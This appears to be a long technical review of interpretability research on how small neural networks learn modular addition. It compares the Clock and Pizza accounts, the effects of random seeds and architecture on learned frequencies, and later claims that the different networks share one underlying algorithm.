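The diagrams of Clocks and Pizzas leave out most of the networks. Only 34.31% of the trained one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and the share was lower in deeper networks, at 9.95% with two layers, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four. Some of the other networks arranged the numbers along a line, and some along three-dimensional loops resembling Lissajous curves, which a point traces when it swings at different frequencies in different directions. Low attention rates also produced non-circular networks. Zhong and colleagues left these networks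 for future study, although they mention "a variety of even more complex procedures" in their summary.

These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers defined a circle. They took the first four principal components of the embedding, which are the four directions in which the numbers vary most. For each, they calculated what share of the variation came from its strongest frequency. They called a network circular only if these shares averaged at least 99.5%. Models A and B both scored about 99.8%.

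A network can fail this test and still use circles. Principal component analysis finds the directions of greatest variation, which need not correspond to single frequencies. If two circles are about equally large, a component can mix waves from both, and plotting such components against each other gives a non-circular loop. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) attribute the non-circular embeddings to this mixing between groups of neurons tuned to different frequencies. If they are right, the low percentages show how rarely the components isolate single frequencies, and the number of networks with an unknown algorithm could be much smaller than the percentages suggest.

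The percentages are also specific to this sample of networks, whose attention rates were chosen randomly, so they do not give the chance that an ordinary transformer will have circular embeddings. Even so, the low shares limit what the diagrams can show, because the finding that circular networks are mostly Clocks or Pizzas applies to only about a third of the one-layer networks and roughly a tenth of the deeper ones. The decline with depth is a particular problem for applying these results to large models, which have dozens of layers, because the method of isolating one clean circle at a time works on fewer of the deeper networks.

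### Architecture and seeds

The paper's summary attributes the different algorithms to small changes in "hyperparameters and initializations" (hyperparameters are settings, such as width, that the researcher chooses before training). The evidence is much stronger for one of these causes than for the other.

There is strong evidence that architecture and hyperparameters affect which algorithm a network learns. Changing the attention rate moved networks from one pattern to the other across many runs, and the boundary shifted steadily with width. Networks without attention also differed from one another. Zhong and colleagues trained one kind that adds the two embeddings before its only hidden layer, and another that concatenates them, joining them end to end into one longer list. The second kind generally had very high distance irrelevance and was more often non-circular. Adding a second hidden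 layer to the first kind made it more Pizza-like. The difference between adding and concatenating remained when the two inputs had separate embeddings.

A network that concatenates its inputs has no attention with which to multiply them, yet its distance irrelevance is high, like the Clock's. After circle isolation, its scores also formed a pattern similar but not identical to the Clock's. High distance irrelevance therefore cannot show that attention multiplies the inputs, and may show only that the network did not begin by adding the embeddings.

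Much less of the evidence isolates the effect of the seed. In the main experiments, every run had its own randomly chosen attention rate, so the runs differed in both seed and architecture. The clearest sign that the seed alone can matter is the Pizza of width 1,024, which appeared only after several attempts with ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues do not report how many attempts they made, or whether the other networks were Clocks or non-circular. Earlier work by Nanda and colleagues showed that seeds change which frequencies a network uses, which is a smaller difference than a change of algorithm.

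Sager and colleagues varied the seed while keeping the architecture fixed. Their networks add modulo 31, concatenate the two inputs and have two hidden layers. They also compared several learning rules, which are methods of calculating and applying weight changes. In their main comparison, distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 for every seed under every rule. Adding the Pizza's waves to a fit that already contained the Clock's waves explained at most another 0.12% of the variance, compared with 19% for artificial Pizza logits. In this architecture, changing the seed never turned a network into a Pizza. The result covers only one modulus and an architecture already known to have high distance irrelevance, so it does not settle how the seed affects networks near the boundary that Zhong and colleagues found. A direct test would fix the width and attention rate close to that boundary,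 train several hundred networks that differ only in their seed, and count the outcomes.

### What Zhong and colleagues concluded

Zhong and colleagues concluded that a network trained on a familiar task will not necessarily learn the familiar algorithm. They proposed that interpretability researchers map an "algorithmic phase space", a chart of which algorithms appear under which conditions, instead of describing a single solution. Their measures are a step towards such a map because a computer can apply them to thousands of networks without anyone reading the weights. They noted that researchers still need systematic ways to find and interpret unfamiliar algorithms, and ways to separate several algorithms, or several copies of one, that run side by side in the same network.

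Their proposal raises the standard of evidence for claims that a mechanism is general. Nanda and colleagues' analysis of one network supports a claim about networks with similar attention and width, and researchers would have to test how far beyond those settings it extends. This standard is hard to meet for large models. Mapping even this small space took the equivalent of 226 days of computing on a single graphics processor, although the researchers expected that repeating the work would take much less. Training hundreds of variants of a large language model to see which algorithms appear is infeasible.

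Zhong and colleagues acknowledged that they had studied only one learning problem, and that the techniques would need significant additional work before they could handle the more complex models used in practice. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues dispute the central conclusion, arguing that the Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm. They computed both measures for hundreds of networks and found that networks with constant attention overlapped substantially with those with ordinary attention, while networks that added their embeddings and networks that concatenated them lay near opposite extremes.

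## What does the random starting point decide?

Nanda and colleagues' five networks differed only in their seed, yet they mostly ended up with different frequencies.

When the modulus is prime, the task favours no frequency over another, so which ones a network uses must depend on chance, through either the starting weights or which pairs happen to be in the training set. If every number is multiplied by 3 (mod 59), the addition table still holds, since 3*a* + 3*b* = 3(*a* + *b*), but a wave that went once round the circle as the numbers ran from 0 to 58 now goes round three times. Other multipliers turn any frequency into any other, and the network receives only arbitrary symbols, which don't distinguish one labelling from another.

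### Which circles survive

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues tried to predict which frequencies a network would keep. Their networks add modulo 59. Each network turns each of the two inputs into an embedding of 128 numbers, joins the embeddings end to end and passes them through two hidden layers of 100 neurons. A random embedding contains all 29 possible frequencies at roughly similar strengths. The researchers tracked the strength of each frequency, which they call its signal, over 30,000 training steps. Three to five frequencies kept a large signal and formed clean circles, while the signals of the others fell almost to zero.

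In one experiment, researchers generated ten random embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the other starting weights and the training pairs. Frequencies with a stronger initial signal tended to survive in a larger proportion of runs (correlation 0.85). But a strong initial signal did not guarantee survival, so the embedding alone does not determine which frequencies survive.

Interventions confirmed that the initial signal has a causal effect on which frequencies survive training. When the researchers made one frequency much stronger than the rest before training, it almost always survived, and when they made it much weaker than average, it rarely did. When they built embeddings with two frequencies far stronger than all the others, the stronger of the two always survived, but sometimes the second strongest did not, and a frequency that had started near zero grew instead.

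Weight decay makes all the signals shrink, but those that shrink more slowly in the first few steps are also more likely to survive. A simple classifier that used both the initial signal and this early change predicted survival with 83.8% accuracy. But only three to five of the 29 frequencies survive, so predicting that every frequency will disappear would be right 83 to 90% of the time. The classifier therefore adds little unless the researchers tested it on equal numbers of survivors and non-survivors.

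The number of surviving circles depends heavily on the settings. It rose with the modulus and the length of the embedding, and fell as weight decay increased. Without weight decay, all the frequencies survived and the network failed to generalise. None of Ding and colleagues' networks naturally ended up with only one circle. They also tried to force networks to use fewer circles. They took the frequency that was strongest at the end of an earlier run and erased all the others from the starting embedding, but training restored some of them and the network finished with four circles. When they started with the two strongest frequencies, the network was accurate and used only those two, whereas starting with two random frequencies produced at least three circles.

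### Why training finds waves

These experiments show which waves remain, but not why a network would use waves. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives an explicit formula for weights that solve the task, in a network simple enough to analyse on paper. The network has one hidden layer, and its activation function squares the preactivation instead of applying ReLU. Each input is one-hot, meaning a list of *p* entries, all 0 except for a 1 at the number's position. There is no embedding, so a neuron's weights are three lists of *p* values: one for *a*, one for *b*, and one that determines how much the neuron adds to each answer's score.

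In Gromov's solution, all three lists are cosines of the same frequency, but they differ in phase, the point in its cycle where a wave starts. The calculation below uses *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, as before.

1. The neuron adds its two input weights to get cos(*wa* + *φ*₁) + cos(*wb* + *φ*₂).
2. Squaring this sum produces several waves, including cos(*w*(*a*+*b*) + *φ*₁ + *φ*₂).
3. The neuron multiplies the result by its output weight for answer *c*, which is cos(*wc* + *φ*₃). If *φ*₃ = *φ*₁ + *φ*₂, the phases cancel in one part of the product, leaving ½ cos *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*). All the other parts keep a phase that varies from neuron to neuron.
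4. The network sums over many neurons. The parts with random phases largely cancel, while the cosines of *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*) reinforce one another at the right answer.

The solution needs enough neurons for the cancellation to work. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) built such networks for a modulus of 97 with random phases. With squaring, 64 neurons gave 96% accuracy and 128 gave almost 100%. With ReLU, 64 neurons gave only 37%, and 256 gave 98%. Gromov found that training arrived at nearly the same solution, with *φ*₁ + *φ*₂ − *φ*₃ concentrated around zero. The trained phases worked better than random ones because training had adjusted them to cancel more completely.

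Gromov's formula shows that waves are sufficient, but other solutions exist. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, describe weights that get every sum right while mixing many frequencies. They argue that training avoids such weights because their margin is smaller. The margin is the correct answer's smallest lead over the runner-up across all input pairs, for a given overall size of the weights. When weight decay is very weak, the weights that minimise the training loss plus the weight-decay penalty have close to the largest possible margin.

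Morwani and colleagues prove that in every solution with the largest margin, each neuron uses a single frequency and every frequency appears in at least one neuron. In the version of the theorem that Liu and Lu (2026) give in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, the phases must also obey Gromov's rule. The reason for using every frequency is that no wrong answer then scores higher than the others. Adding the cosines of *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*) at all (*p*−1)/2 frequencies gives (*p*−1)/2 for the right answer and exactly −½ for each wrong one.

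The theorem applies only to networks with one hidden layer, a squaring activation, one-hot inputs and at least 4(*p*−1) neurons, trained on the complete table. It measures the size of the weights by cubing the length of each neuron's list of weights and adding up the cubes, whereas ordinary weight decay adds up squares. It describes the best solution without proving that training will reach it, although the trained networks in the paper did approach the predicted margin.

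Outside these assumptions, the prediction about single frequencies holds up better than the prediction that every frequency appears. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five of 56 frequencies, and the networks in Ding and colleagues' experiments kept three to five of 29. Both designs use weight decay and pass every number through a shared embedding. When networks receive one-hot inputs, each neuron has its own weights for every number, and wide networks of this kind do cover the range of frequencies. He and colleagues found all 11 frequencies in a network with 512 neurons and a modulus of 23, and Swaroop found frequencies spread roughly evenly from 1 to 48 in networks with 256 neurons and a modulus of 97. The shared embedding is a plausible cause of the difference, but a direct test would have to change only the embedding.

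### How a neuron acquires its frequency

A neuron with random weights starts as a mixture of all the frequencies. He et al. worked out how training turns this mixture into a single wave. Their network uses the same input weights for both numbers, so Gromov's phase rule simplifies to the requirement that the output phase be twice the input phase.

For one frequency in one neuron, let *α* be its strength in the input weights and *β* its strength in the output weights. Let *D* be the misalignment, which is twice the input phase minus the output phase. While the weights are small, they change at approximately these rates:

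- *α* grows at the rate 2*pαβ* cos *D*.
- *β* grows at the rate *pα*² cos *D*.
- *D* shrinks at the rate *p*(4*β* − *α*²/*β*) sin *D*.

A well-aligned wave grows quickly, and a stronger wave comes into alignment sooner. A wave that is misaligned by more than a quarter turn shrinks at first. Other frequencies do not appear in these equations, so at this stage the "competition" that He and colleagues describe is only a difference in speed. Small initial differences become very large. If two frequencies are perfectly aligned and one starts 10% stronger, the equations make the stronger one grow without limit by the time the other has reached 11 times its initial strength. (The equations cease to be accurate before then, because the weights are no longer small.)

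He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, after the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a randomly initialised network already contains small subnetworks that could match the whole network's accuracy if trained alone. Here each frequency's "ticket" in a neuron is its initial strength and misalignment. The researchers prove that if all the frequencies start equally strong, the one with the smallest misalignment will dominate the neuron with high probability.

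The proof covers the early part of training on the complete table, for networks with a squaring activation and small initial weights. Experiments with ReLU gave much the same pattern, with some leakage into other frequencies. Squaring trained less reliably than ReLU, because a few neurons with favourable starting phases outgrew the rest.

Since each neuron's frequency is randomly determined separately, a wide network with one-hot inputs ends up with neurons at every frequency. In such a network the seed determines which neuron gets which frequency, while in Ding and colleagues' networks it determines which frequencies the whole network keeps.

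The seed also determines each neuron's phase. But in a wide network, many neurons share a frequency, and their phases spread almost evenly round the circle, which cancels the unwanted waves, though not perfectly. For 3 + 8 (mod 23), He and colleagues' formula gives the highest score to 11, but it also produces peaks half as high at 6 and 16, which are twice 3 and twice 8.

They tested how much this diversity matters by building networks of 128 neurons with chosen frequencies and phases. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11. When they used every frequency but confined the phases to a fifth of the circle, the loss rose to 4.82, worse than the 3.14 from giving all 23 answers equal probability. Individual phases can therefore vary freely between seeds as long as together they stay spread around the circle.

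### Revisions from later in 2026

He and colleagues describe the weights as waves from the outset, which does not explain where the waves come from. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives them from the training data. For a fixed first number *a*, the addition table matches each second number with an answer *a* places further on, so the data act on a neuron's weights as a shift. Waves are the patterns that every such shift leaves unchanged apart from their phase, so when the starting weights are small, each frequency evolves almost independently. On this account, the waves come from the addition table, which is the same for every seed.

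Wang and colleagues also explain why some neurons never acquire a frequency. Weight decay sets a threshold, and a neuron whose best frequency grows too slowly shrinks towards zero. They tested the theory by running their simplified equations and a real network from the same starting weights. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted the right one for 93% of these. The test used a modulus of 7, which allows only three frequencies, so a random guess would have been right a third of the time. They do not claim that the approximation holds throughout training.

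Swaroop also corrects the description of the input weights, which in ReLU networks looked more like square waves than cosines for all 15 seeds, with most values close to one of two levels. A perfect square wave also contains weaker waves at three and five times its main frequency, with a third and a fifth of its strength. In the wider networks these ratios rose to 0.22 and 0.07, which suggests a shape between a cosine and a square wave. The leakage that He et al. found appeared at the same multiples. The precise waveform thus depends on the activation function but does not seem to depend on the seed.

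The phase rule held almost exactly in Swaroop's networks for neurons with a clear frequency, and removing the other neurons hardly affected accuracy. The rule was visible before the networks generalised. When they first got 99% of their training examples right, their accuracy on new pairs was zero. Swaroop took each neuron's main frequency and phases at that point and replaced its weights with ideal square waves for the inputs and cosines for the outputs. The rebuilt networks got 85% of the new pairs right. This procedure supplies a lot of structure, including equal strength for every neuron, and accuracy was much lower when Swaroop kept the learned strengths and biases. But applying the procedure to random weights gave only chance accuracy, so training had largely settled the frequencies and phases by the end of memorisation.

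The theory is less well supported for tanh, an S-shaped activation function. Wang and colleagues' derivation relies on the activation function having a squared term near zero, which tanh lacks, and their tanh networks generalised poorly. Swaroop's reached 99.6% accuracy, although many of their output phases were half a turn away from the expected sum.

### How small a change is enough

The starting point can also affect how neurons connect. In *Seeing Is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) used brain-inspired modular training, which assigns each neuron a position and penalises long connections. It also swaps neurons within a layer when this shortens the connections, and it produces sparse networks whose wiring is easy to draw. One network trained to add modulo 59 had three separate modules. Removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%.

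Liu and colleagues then kept the same seed and added random noise to the starting weights. Even noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶ made the final wiring between the second layer and the output "quite different", although the modules mostly stayed in place. They conjecture that training has many branching points at which a tiny difference can lead to another solution. The layouts varied more across different seeds, but the networks usually had an odd number of modules, and a small pattern of three neurons feeding one appeared repeatedly.

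The evidence for this sensitivity comes from comparing drawings of a few networks. The swaps may also have amplified the noise, since a tiny difference can determine whether two neurons change places. Swapping neurons changes the drawing but not what the network computes. The result shows that the exact wiring is sensitive to tiny differences under this training method, but not that noise of 10⁻⁶ would change the frequencies or the algorithm in an ordinary network.

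Differences between runs also complicate the study of training. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 97 from 15 seeds and briefly tripled the weight decay at various points. Fifteen internal measurements helped predict how a network's response at one point would compare with its response at other points in the same run. They did not reliably identify points in other runs where a network would respond in the same way. Their apparent advantage was 16%, but a scrambled control often produced one at least as large. A measurement that tracks progress within one run may therefore not reliably show whether two runs have reached the same stage.

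### What to compare across seeds

A network's exact wiring and each neuron's frequency and phase depend on the random seed. In networks that keep only a few frequencies, the seed also affects which ones they keep. If the architecture and activation function stay the same, networks trained from different seeds still use waves of roughly the same shape, follow the same phase rule and rely on several frequencies. Researchers comparing two seeds should therefore look for the same relations between frequencies and phases. If frequency 14 is missing from one network, that is not evidence of a different algorithm.

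Some of this variation may be specific to modular addition. With a prime modulus, all frequencies are interchangeable, so a network performs equally well whichever ones it learns. When the training data make some features more useful than others, the starting weights may have less influence on which ones a network learns.

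## Are the different algorithms versions of a single one?

Networks trained from different seeds can follow the same rules even when no neuron in one has a counterpart in another. The same might be true of networks with different architectures, including those that Zhong and colleagues sorted into Clocks and Pizzas. McCracken and colleagues argue for this, describing a template for modular addition that they believe every network follows. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, a team that includes all five of those researchers, compare the shapes of the networks' representations and conclude that Clock and Pizza networks are nearly the same.

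Both papers rely on the simple neuron, whose preactivation is cos(*wa* + *φ*₁) + cos(*wb* + *φ*₂), the sum of one wave in each input at the same frequency. If a trained transformer's neurons are simple, that is evidence against the Clock account. In a Clock, attention multiplies the two inputs' waves, so the feed-forward layer should receive waves in *a* + *b*. Simple neurons receive only separate waves in *a* and *b*, so any multiplication has to happen afterwards, at the ReLU.

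### Adding by remainders

McCracken and colleagues base their template on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits one large remainder problem into smaller ones. For example, a modulus of 91 can be factored into 7 × 13. Since 7 and 13 have no common factor, a number's remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine it uniquely among the numbers from 0 to 90.

To add 45 and 56, first work out their remainders. Divided by 7, they leave 3 and 0, which add up to 3. Divided by 13, they leave 6 and 4, which add up to 10. The numbers that leave 3 after division by 7 are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on. Those that leave 10 after division by 13 are 10, 23, 36, 49 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists, and 45 + 56 is indeed 10 (mod 91). (McCracken and colleagues use the same two remainders as an example, but their main text misprints the 13 as a 3.)

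Mathematicians call each of these lists a coset. A wave of frequency 13 can represent one because it repeats every 7 numbers, so it has the same value at 3, 10, 17 and 24. An idealised network could have seven neurons of frequency 13 and thirteen of frequency 7. Each neuron would be active for a single coset and would add to the scores of the answers in it. Only the right answer would have its score raised by neurons of both frequencies.

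This fails for a prime modulus such as 59, where no wave of whole-number frequency repeats early. McCracken and colleagues expected networks to use the exact theorem whenever the modulus had factors. But the networks often learned only one frequency that matched a factor, alongside others that did not, and neurons tuned to either kind behaved alike. The researchers therefore loosened the idea to approximate cosets, which are runs of adjacent numbers on a frequency's circle.

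Model A, the Pizza model that Zhong and colleagues analysed, has a circle of frequency 17. Seven steps of 17 make 119, which is two full turns of 59 plus one, so numbers 7 apart are neighbours on this circle. The run 55, 3, 10, 17, 24 is an approximate coset, and a wave of frequency 17 is nearly constant across it. On Model A's other main circles, at frequencies 3 and 44, neighbours are 20 and 4 apart respectively. If the right answer is 10 and the three waves are equally strong, 10 scores 3, 17 scores 0.56, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, which are 20 away from 10, score 1.94.

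McCracken and colleagues call this intersection of approximate cosets the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. It describes, in terms of remainders, the same reinforcement between waves that makes several frequencies useful in a Clock. They prove that simple neurons are active only on approximate cosets, but their definition of an approximate coset allows a run of any length, and they acknowledge that every sinusoid satisfies the theorem. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether trained neurons are simple.

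### How many frequencies the template needs

The template also includes a prediction about the number of frequencies. McCracken and colleagues give each frequency a wave of height 1, so that with *m* frequencies the right answer scores *m*. They then estimate how many randomly chosen frequencies it takes for the right answer to lead every other by more than *δm*, with probability at least *s*:

*m* > (2 ln *p* − 2 ln(2 − 2*s*)) / (ln(π/*δ*) − 1)

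For a modulus of 59 and a probability of 0.9, *δ* = 0.1 gives 4.6, so five frequencies are enough for the right answer to score 5 while every wrong answer scores below 4.5. A lead of half the total (*δ* = 0.5) takes 14 frequencies.

The derivation treats a choice of *m* frequencies as a point in an *m*-dimensional box. A wrong answer scores too high only if all the waves are near their peaks at that answer. This happens in small balls scattered through the box, and adding up their volumes gives the formula. McCracken and colleagues describe the result as a heuristic because they replace each cosine with a parabola and assume that every frequency contributes equally.

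Since *δ* and *s* can vary, the formula predicts how the number of frequencies grows with the modulus better than it predicts the exact number. With *δ* at about 0.16 and *s* at 0.5, it reduces to *m* > ln *p*, or 4.5 for a modulus of 91, which is close to what the researchers found in their networks. But they say it isn't clear which values of *δ* and *s* are realistic. To check the growth rate, which is easier to test, they counted the frequencies in networks without attention for moduli from 3 to 4,999, and in transformers for moduli from 7 to 4,013. Logarithmic curves fitted the counts very closely, whether the attention was constant, ordinary or absent.

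### Tests on trained networks

To test whether neurons are simple, McCracken and colleagues trained networks with one to four hidden layers, again with constant, ordinary or no attention. They trained ten networks for each combination of learning rate and weight decay, then replaced the neurons with fitted formulas. A combination passed only if all ten networks still got every sum right, and a large share of the combinations passed. Formulas using waves in *a* and waves in *b* were enough at every layer of the networks without attention, but only at the first layer of the transformers, whose later layers also needed waves in *a* + *b*.

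This is good evidence because the researchers tested the formulas by substituting them for the originals. It also covers a wide range of networks, with 500 trained for each architecture at each of several widths. A single wave fit better as the layer widened from 512 to about 16,000 neurons. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues contrast this finding with that of Nanda and colleagues, who described neurons using products of waves as well as single waves. Some of the contrast may come from whether the researchers measured neurons before or after the ReLU, since a neuron that is a plain sum before the ReLU contains a product after it.

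The tests also help explain why some networks use every available frequency and others only a handful. McCracken and colleagues compared networks with one hidden layer and the same training settings but different inputs. Networks with one-hot inputs learned every frequency, while those with a trainable embedding learned far fewer. One-hot networks given a second hidden layer also learned far fewer. So the embedding does cause the difference between the single-layer networks, although the researchers don't know how. The template requires a logarithmic number of frequencies, so as it stands it does not fit one-hot networks with a single hidden layer.

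The results for composite moduli are harder to interpret. With a modulus of 66, all the architectures learned frequencies that match exact cosets more often than other frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues call this strong evidence for the template. With a modulus of 91, networks without attention showed no such bias across 100,000 seeds. They call this strong evidence too, because it suggests that networks handle prime and composite moduli in the same way. But neither result tests the template if it is compatible with both.

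### Discs and doughnuts

McCracken and colleagues' template describes how frequencies combine, but Clocks and Pizzas differ in what happens within a single frequency. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues address this difference by examining the shape that the inputs form in the preactivations of all the neurons in a frequency cluster.

By the angle addition formula, cos(*wa* + *φ*₁) equals cos *φ*₁ cos *wa* − sin *φ*₁ sin *wa*. A simple neuron's preactivation is therefore a weighted sum of cos *wa*, sin *wa*, cos *wb* and sin *wb*. The shape depends on how the two phases relate across the cluster.

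- If *φ*₁ equals *φ*₂ in every neuron, each neuron gives *a*'s coordinates the same weights as *b*'s. The cluster then carries only two numbers, cos *wa* + cos *wb* and sin *wa* + sin *wb*. These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, and they fill a disc.
- If *φ*₁ and *φ*₂ are independent, the cluster carries all four numbers. The angles of *a* and *b* can vary separately, so the inputs lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

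The Clock's representation is the circle (cos *w*(*a*+*b*), sin *w*(*a*+*b*)), and no weighted sum of those four numbers produces it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues correctly conclude that the Clock "cannot" occur under the theorem's assumptions, but this follows almost entirely from the assumption that neurons are simple, which already excludes waves in *a* + *b*.

The phases also affect the outputs, which strengthens the case for a single algorithm. Suppose a cluster contains many simple neurons whose phases are spread evenly around the circle, as He and colleagues found in their networks, and that the output weights follow Gromov's rule, with a phase of *φ*₁ + *φ*₂. Let *Δ* be the mismatch, *φ*₁ − *φ*₂.

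1. The preactivation equals 2 cos((*w*(*a*−*b*) + *Δ*)/2) cos((*w*(*a*+*b*) + *φ*₁ + *φ*₂)/2).
2. The ReLU turns the second cosine into a mixture that includes a wave at twice the angle, cos(*w*(*a*+*b*) + *φ*₁ + *φ*₂).
3. The output weights pick out this wave and cancel the phases. Neurons with mismatch *Δ* together add a constant multiple of |cos((*w*(*a*−*b*) + *Δ*)/2)| cos *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*) to the logit of answer *c*.

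When every *Δ* is zero, the result is exactly the Pizza's formula. When the mismatches take all values equally often, the first factor averages out to a constant, leaving the Clock's formula. Neurons with a given mismatch act like a Pizza whose blind spot has moved, and a cluster with every mismatch has no blind spot. This explains why networks that concatenate their embeddings can produce Clock-like outputs without using attention to multiply. It also means a network can pass gradually from one formula to the other without changing the kind of neuron it uses.

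### A second look at Models A and B

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had used as their main examples, and analysed one frequency cluster from each. In both clusters, the first two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in the preactivations, and the points filled a disc. A network that adds its embeddings showed the same pattern. In a network that concatenates them, four components each explained about 25% of the variance, as expected for a torus.

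The plots count against a Clock in Model B. In an ideal Clock, every pair with the same sum would land on the same point of a ring, but Model B's points also filled the inside. The 99% figure does not rule out a Clock by itself, because the Clock's circle is also two-dimensional.

For simple neurons, the figure also limits how far apart the phases can be. The share of variance outside the disc is the average of sin²(*Δ*/2), which is a half for independent phases. For this share to be below 1%, the typical phase difference *Δ* must be less than about 11.5°, or under two positions on a circle of 59 numbers. Model B's cluster is therefore close to the Pizza end of the range.

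After the ReLU, the clusters in both models were most active when *a* and *b* were close together on the circle. Zhong and colleagues had treated dependence on this distance as the distinguishing feature of the Pizza algorithm.

### Phases in hundreds of networks

Two networks might be unrepresentative, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained many more with one hidden layer. The main text gives 703 networks across four architectures, but two appendices give 703 of each, which would make 2,812. For every neuron, they recorded the pair (*a*, *b*) at which it was most active and the centre of its activity over all pairs. After they renumbered the inputs to make the neurons comparable, a neuron with matched phases peaked on the diagonal, where *a* = *b*.

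They compared architectures by maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero when the distributions are identical. The main text gives the distance between constant and ordinary attention as 0.0237 for the peaks and 0.0181 for the centres. An appendix gives slightly larger values for this comparison and also lists values for the other pairs of architectures.

| Architectures compared | Distance between peaks | Distance between centres |
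|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| Constant attention and added embeddings | 0.097 | 0.058 |
| Ordinary attention and added embeddings | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| Ordinary attention and concatenated embeddings | 0.172 | 0.195 |
| Constant attention and concatenated embeddings | 0.199 | 0.213 |
| Added and concatenated embeddings | 0.289 | 0.261 |

The two kinds of attention are clearly the most similar pair, but every difference in the table is statistically significant, including the smallest (*p* = 0.0084). The researchers drew 20,000 points from each distribution, enough to detect very slight differences, so significance here shows only that the distributions are not identical.

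Compared with constant-attention networks, ordinary-attention networks are further from those with added embeddings and closer to those with concatenated embeddings. Ordinary attention appears to make the phases match slightly less closely, as one would expect if it helps a network behave more like a Clock. However, the ordinary-attention networks were also trained with three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight decay, so attention may not be the only cause.

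### Counting holes

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used Betti numbers to classify representations in networks with up to three layers, with 100 seeds for each type of network. Betti numbers count a shape's separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollow spaces. They are 1, 0 and 0 for a disc, 1, 1 and 0 for a circle, and 1, 2 and 1 for a torus.

In the first layer, both kinds of transformer and the networks that add their embeddings mostly had discs, while the networks that concatenate them had tori. From the second layer on, the transformers and the adding networks had either discs or circles, and the concatenating networks changed directly from tori to circles. The two kinds of attention gave almost the same results at every depth, although ordinary attention produced fewer discs in the later layers.

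Any solid blob has the same Betti numbers as a disc, so these numbers alone do not show that a blob comes from the Pizza algorithm. The method also misses small holes. It classified some networks' final logits as discs, but every one the researchers checked by hand was a ring with a narrow opening. A clean Clock would produce a ring with a wide opening, so this weakness probably does not explain the first-layer discs, but it does make discs and circles harder to tell apart later in the network.

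### The differences that remain

Networks with constant attention and networks with ordinary attention have overlapping but different scores on Zhong and colleagues' two measures, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues put the distance between the two groups at 0.775 for gradient symmetricity, which they calculated from all 59³ combinations of inputs and answers, and at 0.208 for distance irrelevance. They label these differences "very strong" and "moderate" in their tables but call them small in their commentary. They also conclude that the transformers are "far from vector addition", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the transformers' neurons form a vector-addition disc.

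They argue that the measures only detect whether a network's phases match. This fits the formula above and explains why networks that add and networks that concatenate lie at opposite extremes. But a mismatch in phases is a real internal difference, so the networks still differ under this interpretation of the measures.

When Zhong and colleagues left Model B only one circle, its accuracy did not depend on the difference between the inputs. This remains puzzling because a cluster with closely matched phases should do worst when the inputs are opposite each other. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attribute the variation on the measures among networks with ordinary attention to how well their frequencies complement one another and how far their neurons' activity moves off the diagonal. But complementary frequencies cannot help when only one circle is left, and the activity should stay near the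 diagonal in a cluster that is 99% disc. Perhaps removing circles from the embedding also changed the attention pattern, so that the isolated network no longer worked like the intact one.

In the first layer of transformers with ordinary attention, and only there, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a few neurons that would suit a Clock, combining the simple form with a wave in *a* + *b* at the same frequency. They take this to mean that attention acts as a nonlinearity too weak to supply every neuron with such waves. This is consistent with Nanda and colleagues' finding that two of four heads multiplied waves. The claim that the Clock does not arise naturally is therefore too strong if it rules out any multiplication by attention, but reasonable if it means that attention is not responsible for most of the computation.

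*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a workshop abstract by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, gives a more careful version. It states that both architectures contain both patterns, with Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like interactions in later layers and in the logits. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza partly describe different places in the same network.

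### Non-circular networks

Most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained failed their test for circular embeddings. McCracken and colleagues say they have solved this problem, and their evidence is one network without attention that adds modulo 91. Its first two principal components both had frequency 35 and formed a circle when plotted together. So did the third and fourth, both with frequency 8. Plotting two components with different frequencies, the first and third, produced one of the strange loops that Zhong and colleagues had reported.

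This explains the loops but not why some networks failed Zhong and colleagues' test. A network whose components each had one clean frequency would pass, however odd the plots of mismatched pairs looked. The networks that failed must have had components that mixed frequencies, or failed for some other reason.

The neuron fits provide better, though indirect, evidence. McCracken and colleagues found simple first-layer neurons in the vast majority of cases without selecting networks for circular embeddings, so many networks with messy embeddings probably have simple neurons too. But their transformers had either constant or fully ordinary attention, while Zhong and colleagues also varied attention between those extremes. Applying the neuron fits to the original non-circular networks would settle the question.

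### At what level are they the same?

The evidence supports a shared role for first-layer neurons in all four architectures, and a nearly identical first-layer representation under the two kinds of attention. It less clearly supports a shared algorithm.

McCracken and colleagues compare their template to breadth-first search, a procedure for exploring a network of connections. Programmers can implement that procedure with different data structures, and McCracken and colleagues grant that "very different pizza or clock circuits" could compute the features the template needs. An appendix places their universal algorithm at the top of the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis, which are what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and how its physical parts carry this out. Zhong and colleagues' claim was about the second level, so a common template at the top level is compatible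 with everything they said, and the first paper alone would not refute them.

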